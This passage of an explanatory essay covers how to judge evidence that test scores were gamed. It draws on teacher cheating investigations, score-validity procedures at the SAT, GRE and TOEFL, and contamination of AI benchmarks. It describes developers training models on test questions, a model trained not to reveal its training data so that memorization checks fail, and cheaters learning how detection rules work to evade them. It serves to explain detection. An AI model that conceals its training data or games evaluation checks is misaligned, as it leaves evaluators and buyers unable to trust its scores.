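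The researchers checked the assumptions about scores on Winogrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions about pronouns. They used Qwen2.5 models and treated size as a stand-in for quality. According to the curves they fitted, 18 training steps of eight examples each were enough to change the ranking before any shared preparation. After 3,000 steps of shared preparation, changing it would have taken at least 384,668 more steps. The second figure is an extrapolation, but even a much smaller number of steps would discourage most developers.

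On real leaderboards, scores are noisy and developers have to guess how good their rivals are, whereas this model treats quality as a single fixed number for each benchmark. The assumption about limits also leaves out contamination. Practice can raise a weak model only so far, but one that has memorized the answers can score close to 100%. If shared preparation made ordinary practice pointless, a developer determined to climb the leaderboard would have more reason to train on the test itself.

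## How much evidence is enough to accuse or to clear?

A school district rarely sees a teacher alter answer sheets, and a buyer rarely sees a developer train a model on a benchmark's own questions. They have to judge from flags, retests and logs, which are seldom conclusive. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each finding should change their minds:

odds of gaming after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

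The *odds* are the probability that the unit gamed its score divided by the probability that it didn't. The *likelihood ratio* is the share of gaming units that produce the finding divided by the share of honest units that do.

Suppose 5% of a district's teachers game their mathematics scores, and an analyst's rule flags 60% of them and 3% of the honest teachers. Before the flag, the odds that a teacher gamed are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 60/3 = 20, so the odds after a flag are 20 to 19, and a flagged teacher has about a 51% chance of having gamed. In a district of 1,000 teachers, the rule would flag 30 who gamed and 28 or 29 who did not.

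The rule passes 97% of honest teachers, yet nearly half of those it flags are honest, because honest teachers are so much more common. The chance that a flagged teacher gamed therefore depends heavily on the assumed share of teachers who game. It would be 17% if only 1% of teachers gamed, and 83% if 20% did. The estimate for Chicago, at least 4 to 5% of classrooms a year, makes 5% a reasonable guess for a similar school system. For AI models, any such figure is much more of a guess.

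If the district then finds evidence that is ten times more likely under gaming than under honesty, the odds that the teacher gamed rise to 200 to 19, a probability of about 91%. Evidence that favors honesty by the same factor lowers the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%, which is still about twice the probability for a teacher picked at random.

### Findings that share a cause

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the flag doesn't change how informative the next finding is. Suppose the further finding is a sharp fall in the class's scores on a retest. It happens to 80% of teachers who gamed and 8% of honest teachers in general, which gives the ratio of 10. But many of the honest teachers with a flag got it through luck, and luck that produces a high score also makes a fall likely. If 40% of flagged honest teachers have a sharp fall, the ratio is only 2, and the probability of gaming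 is 68% instead of 91%. The correct calculation is

ratio for both findings = ratio for the flag × ratio for the fall *among flagged teachers*

Real flagging systems can make it easy to mistake several effects of one cause for independent evidence. The education agency of Washington, DC, reported in OSSE (2014) that it had searched the previous year's test results for six warning signs, including large score gains, better results on multiple-choice than on written questions, and unusual results on questions that had not appeared before. Two or more signs were enough to trigger an investigation. A class that had spent months practicing on old multiple-choice papers might show all three of these signs, but they would all result from that practice.

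The DC investigations show why a flag shouldn't be treated as proof of cheating. OSSE selected 45 of 2,032 groups of pupils, a few of them at random. Investigators found tampering or academic fraud in four groups, lesser violations in six and administrative errors in seven. The other 28 had no findings, though one of the selected schools had closed before anyone could investigate it. Investigators may also have missed some cheating, but four out of 45 is about 9%, far below 51%.

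### What each explanation predicts

An analyst can choose the next check by looking for one whose result would differ depending on which explanation is true. In the table, a retest is the same test given again under supervision, and fresh items are new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

| Explanation | Retest | Fresh items | Other tests of the same domain | Later outcomes | Process evidence |
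|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Falls | Falls | Ordinary | Ordinary | Nothing unusual |
| Narrow skill † | Stays high | Stays high | High | Good in this domain only | Nothing unusual |
| Targeted preparation | Stays high | Mostly stays high | Lower, especially in a new format | Much of the gain fades | Lessons or training data aimed at the test |
| Different constructs † | Stays high | Stays high | High | Good in this domain only | Nothing unusual |
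| Ceiling | Stays high | Stays high | High | Good in other domains too | Other scores near the maximum |
| Leaked or altered answers | Falls, unless leaked questions return | Falls | Ordinary | Ordinary or poor | Erasures, matching errors, memorized text |

† No column separates these two rows.

The narrow-skill and different-constructs explanations make the same predictions because they can describe the same facts. If Teacher D is superb at teaching mathematics and ordinary at teaching reading, a colleague may call D a specialist or say that the two tests measure different things. Every column concerns D's own results, which are the same either way. The correlation between the tests among other teachers can show which description is better, but an accuser doesn't need to know, because D is honest under both.

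Chance and altered answers differ only in the last column. A district that has destroyed its answer sheets may not be able to tell a lucky class from one whose teacher changed a few answers, though a very large fall in scores would still be hard to put down to luck. Rerunning the same benchmark on a model also can't show whether a high score came from lucky questions or memorized answers.

A unit can also belong in two rows. The Garfield pupils may have both known calculus and copied an answer, so passing the retest had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for copying.

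### The cost of each mistake

Whether 51% or 91% is enough depends on what happens next. If the only choice is between acting and doing nothing, acting is better on average when the probability of gaming exceeds

cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a false clearance)

A wrongly dismissed teacher can lose a career and a reputation. If the district considers this 19 times as bad as keeping a teacher who cheated, the threshold for dismissal is 19/20, or 95%, so even the teacher at 91% should keep the job until there is more evidence. Sending a supervisor to retest the class does much less harm. If an unnecessary retest is a quarter as bad as missing a cheat, the threshold for retesting is 20%, and the flag alone is enough to justify it.

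A strict standard protects honest teachers but misses many who gamed. Suppose the further finding appears for half of the flagged teachers who gamed and for 5% of the flagged honest ones. If the district accuses only flagged teachers who also have the further finding, it will accuse about 15 who gamed and one or two honest ones. The other 35 who gamed will not be accused. Their pupils may miss extra help because the pupils' scores look healthy, and honest colleagues will look worse by comparison or lose bonuses.

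A company choosing an AI model has different costs. Suppose it would lose $40,000 by buying a model with an inflated score and $10,000 by passing over a good one. Without further evidence, it should avoid the model if the chance of inflation is above 20%. But it can also spend $2,000 testing the model on its own tasks. If that test would settle the question, the best choice is:

- buy the model without testing if the chance of inflation is below 5%
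- test it if the chance is between 5% and 80%
- look elsewhere if the chance is above 80%

At 51%, testing costs $2,000, while rejecting the model untested has an expected cost of $4,900. The company can do all this without accusing the developer. A public accusation needs stronger evidence, particularly against a small developer with few other products, because readers may remember the charge long after it has been disproved.

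### How testing organizations handle disputed scores

The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, advised states in *Testing and Data Integrity in the Administration of Statewide Student Assessment Programs* (2012) to use statistical results only to identify cases that deserve further investigation. Its list of things to look for includes classes whose mathematics scores are outliers given their reading scores, which is how the analyst flagged Teacher D. The council also called for several methods of analysis, controls on false detections, and a right of appeal. Its later position statement, *Test Security for Large Scale Educational, Credentialing, and Workplace Testing* (2019), allows for an investigation to end with no finding at all.

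Neither document gives a threshold. In *D.C. Schools Chancellor Says Districts Need Cheating Investigation Guidelines* (Samuels, 2012), Kaya Henderson, who ran the public schools in Washington, complained that there was no nationally accepted analysis for deciding when scores are suspect. Agencies therefore choose their own thresholds. For its 2014 tests, OSSE flagged groups whose answer patterns were at least four standard deviations more unusual than the state average.

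People in the field disagree about how much statistics can establish. Caveon, a test-security company, argues that statistics can show that a score is invalid but can never prove cheating. The *Handbook of Quantitative Methods for Detecting Cheating on Tests* starts from the claim that statistical evidence often requires a smaller inferential leap than more common kinds of evidence. Both can be right, because a long run of matching errors may be far more reliable than an anonymous tip and still not show who copied from whom, or whether the teacher supplied the answers.

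Testing companies avoid part of this problem by asking only whether a score is valid. College Board's *SAT Score Validity Process*, a 2020 guide to disputes over the American college admission test, describes these steps:

1. Staff hold a questioned score and review it, for instance by comparing the student's answers with other students' answers and the student's scores across sections.
2. If they find substantial evidence that the score is invalid, the student can cancel it for a refund, take a free retest or ask for further review.
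3. A retest confirms the score if each section is no more than 90 points below the original, so a 600 needs at least 510.
4. In a further review, a separate board examines the evidence, and the College Board releases the score if even one member finds the evidence insufficient.
5. If the board is unanimous, the student can still cancel, retest or go to arbitration.

The 90-point margin allows for ordinary variation between tests, and a student who does better on the retest keeps the higher score. The arbitrator decides only whether the College Board followed its process in good faith. In a 2017 booklet on its licensing tests for teachers, ETS offered arbitration on whether it had substantial evidence, which is much closer to what the test taker cares about.

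Very few students face this process. The College Board told HuffPost that it had flagged close to 2,000 of the 2 million students in the class of 2018 who took the SAT, or about one in a thousand.

*Substantial evidence* is a low standard. ETS's *GRE Information Bulletin* (2026), the current rules for a graduate-school admissions test, defines it as enough evidence to persuade a reasonable person and sets it below a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Taken literally, this standard could let ETS cancel a score that was slightly more likely to be valid than invalid. The bulletin lists "inconsistent performance on different parts of the test" as possible evidence, so an uneven profile can count against an honest applicant.

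Such a standard is easier to defend when the test taker can quickly repeat the test for free, because a mistake then does less harm. The GRE rules guarantee test takers in the United States written notice, a chance to respond and a choice of options, which may include a voucher for another test. They don't guarantee the same to test takers elsewhere, and nobody can appeal to ETS against its decision.

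The TOEFL, an ETS test of English for non-native speakers, shows what can happen without a free retest. *TOEFL Scores Cancelled Due to Inconsistent Performance*, a post on a tutor's blog called TOEFL Resources, reproduces an ETS notice cancelling a score from December 2024. ETS cancelled it because the test taker's reading or listening did not match their speaking, and because their timing was inconsistent between sections. In *More on Score Cancellations Due to Jagged Profiles*, the tutor writes that ETS used to offer a refund, a free retest or an appeal, but stopped in late 2022. He objects that people must pay for a second test to prove their ability when nobody has accused them of cheating.

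The objection is strong. Someone who learned English from books may read it far better than they speak it, and given the table, an obvious check is another supervised reading test. ETS may have had further evidence that it left out of the notice, but nobody can tell a self-taught reader from a cheat by an uneven profile alone.

American courts have given testing companies considerable freedom to question scores. Caveon notes that two federal appeals courts, in 1989 and 1999, held that the companies validly exercised their contractual rights when they relied on score gains and signs of copying to do so. But arbitrators have sometimes sided with the student. FairTest, a group critical of standardized testing, describes in *ETS Loses Cheating Arbitration* a football recruit whose SAT score ETS invalidated after an anonymous informant said he had copied. The arbitrator found that ETS lacked substantial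 evidence.

Organizations can also limit the damage from a mistaken suspicion. Michigan Language Assessment's *Security and Malpractice* treats large discrepancies between test sections as an irregularity, but test takers who are cleared receive a normal report that does not mention the delay in their results.

### What AI developers disclose

Operators of AI leaderboards set their own rules. Disclosure rules like ARC Prize's cover how a model was run, but not its training data.

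*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the leading models of 30 developers. By September 2024, only nine had released their training data or published usable figures on how much of it overlapped with the tests. Since the other 21 had done neither, failing to disclose this is weak evidence against any one developer.

Disclosure doesn't prove that a score is clean either. GPT-4 was among the nine, yet the paper uses it as a cautionary example. OpenAI had reported strong results on a set of programming problems and said there was no contamination. Others then found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. The researchers set only a minimum standard for disclosure and did not judge the quality of each developer's method.

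If outsiders can't see the training data, a dispute over cheating can go on indefinitely. Some people accused OpenAI of cheating on ARC-AGI with its o3 model, and OpenAI denied it. Outsiders can test a model for memorized text, but such tests are unreliable if the developer has trained the model not to reveal what it was trained on.

### When people prepare for the checks

That kind of training is a way to game a check instead of the original test. A teacher who knows that the district counts erasures can give out the answers beforehand, and one who knows that it compares mathematics scores with reading scores can cheat in both subjects.

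In the district from the start of this section, the rule flagged 60% of the teachers who gamed. Suppose teachers who game learn how the rule works and it now flags only 20% of them, while still flagging 3% of honest teachers. The chance that a flagged teacher gamed then falls from 51% to 26%. The chance that an unflagged teacher gamed rises from 2.1% to 4.2%, close to the 5% chance before the check. Announcing a check can therefore make it much less useful for clearing people as well as for accusing them.

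Random selection is harder to evade. A 2013 law required Washington to include some randomly chosen classrooms in its investigations, and teachers could not avoid these random checks by staying below a threshold. Random checks also help to estimate how common cheating is, which is the starting figure in Bayes' rule. But they catch few cheaters. If a city inspects 20 of 2,000 classrooms at random, a teacher who cheats has a 1% chance of being inspected.

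Keeping questions secret makes it harder to prepare for them specifically. Examiners can mix unused questions with old ones, so a class with leaked answers does well only on the old ones. AI evaluators can keep a whole benchmark private, but outsiders must then trust the organization that runs it unless an independent party can inspect the questions.

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues used a mathematical model of an evaluator and a developer to study the effect of keeping test tasks secret. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving at anything else. If the evaluator draws a task at random from a hidden collection, the developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up. This preparation is ideal for the public only if the developer's guesses match what users need.

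A score from one random task is very noisy, so evaluators use more of them, and every task they reveal helps the developer to guess what comes next. Truong and colleagues derived an upper limit on the resulting harm, which is proportional to

m / (m + N)

where m is the number of tasks drawn so far and N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten drawn each week, this fraction reaches 34% after a year. With 50 a week, it reaches 72%. The larger sample does give steadier scores. If a model's results on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the noise is about 2.8 points with 50 tasks and 6.3 with ten.

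Regularly replacing the questions makes memorized answers useless, but a developer can still learn what kind of question to expect. Truong and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators must keep adding new kinds of task, using outside feedback to find what they have missed. However, a changing benchmark makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

Secrecy also conflicts with fairness to the accused. NCME advises telling people under suspicion what the allegation is and whether it came from a statistical analysis or a report. A district can hide its thresholds and questions until after the test, but a teacher can't answer a charge without seeing the evidence behind it. Once the district has properly explained one case, other teachers can learn how it detects cheating, so the district may need a different method the following year.
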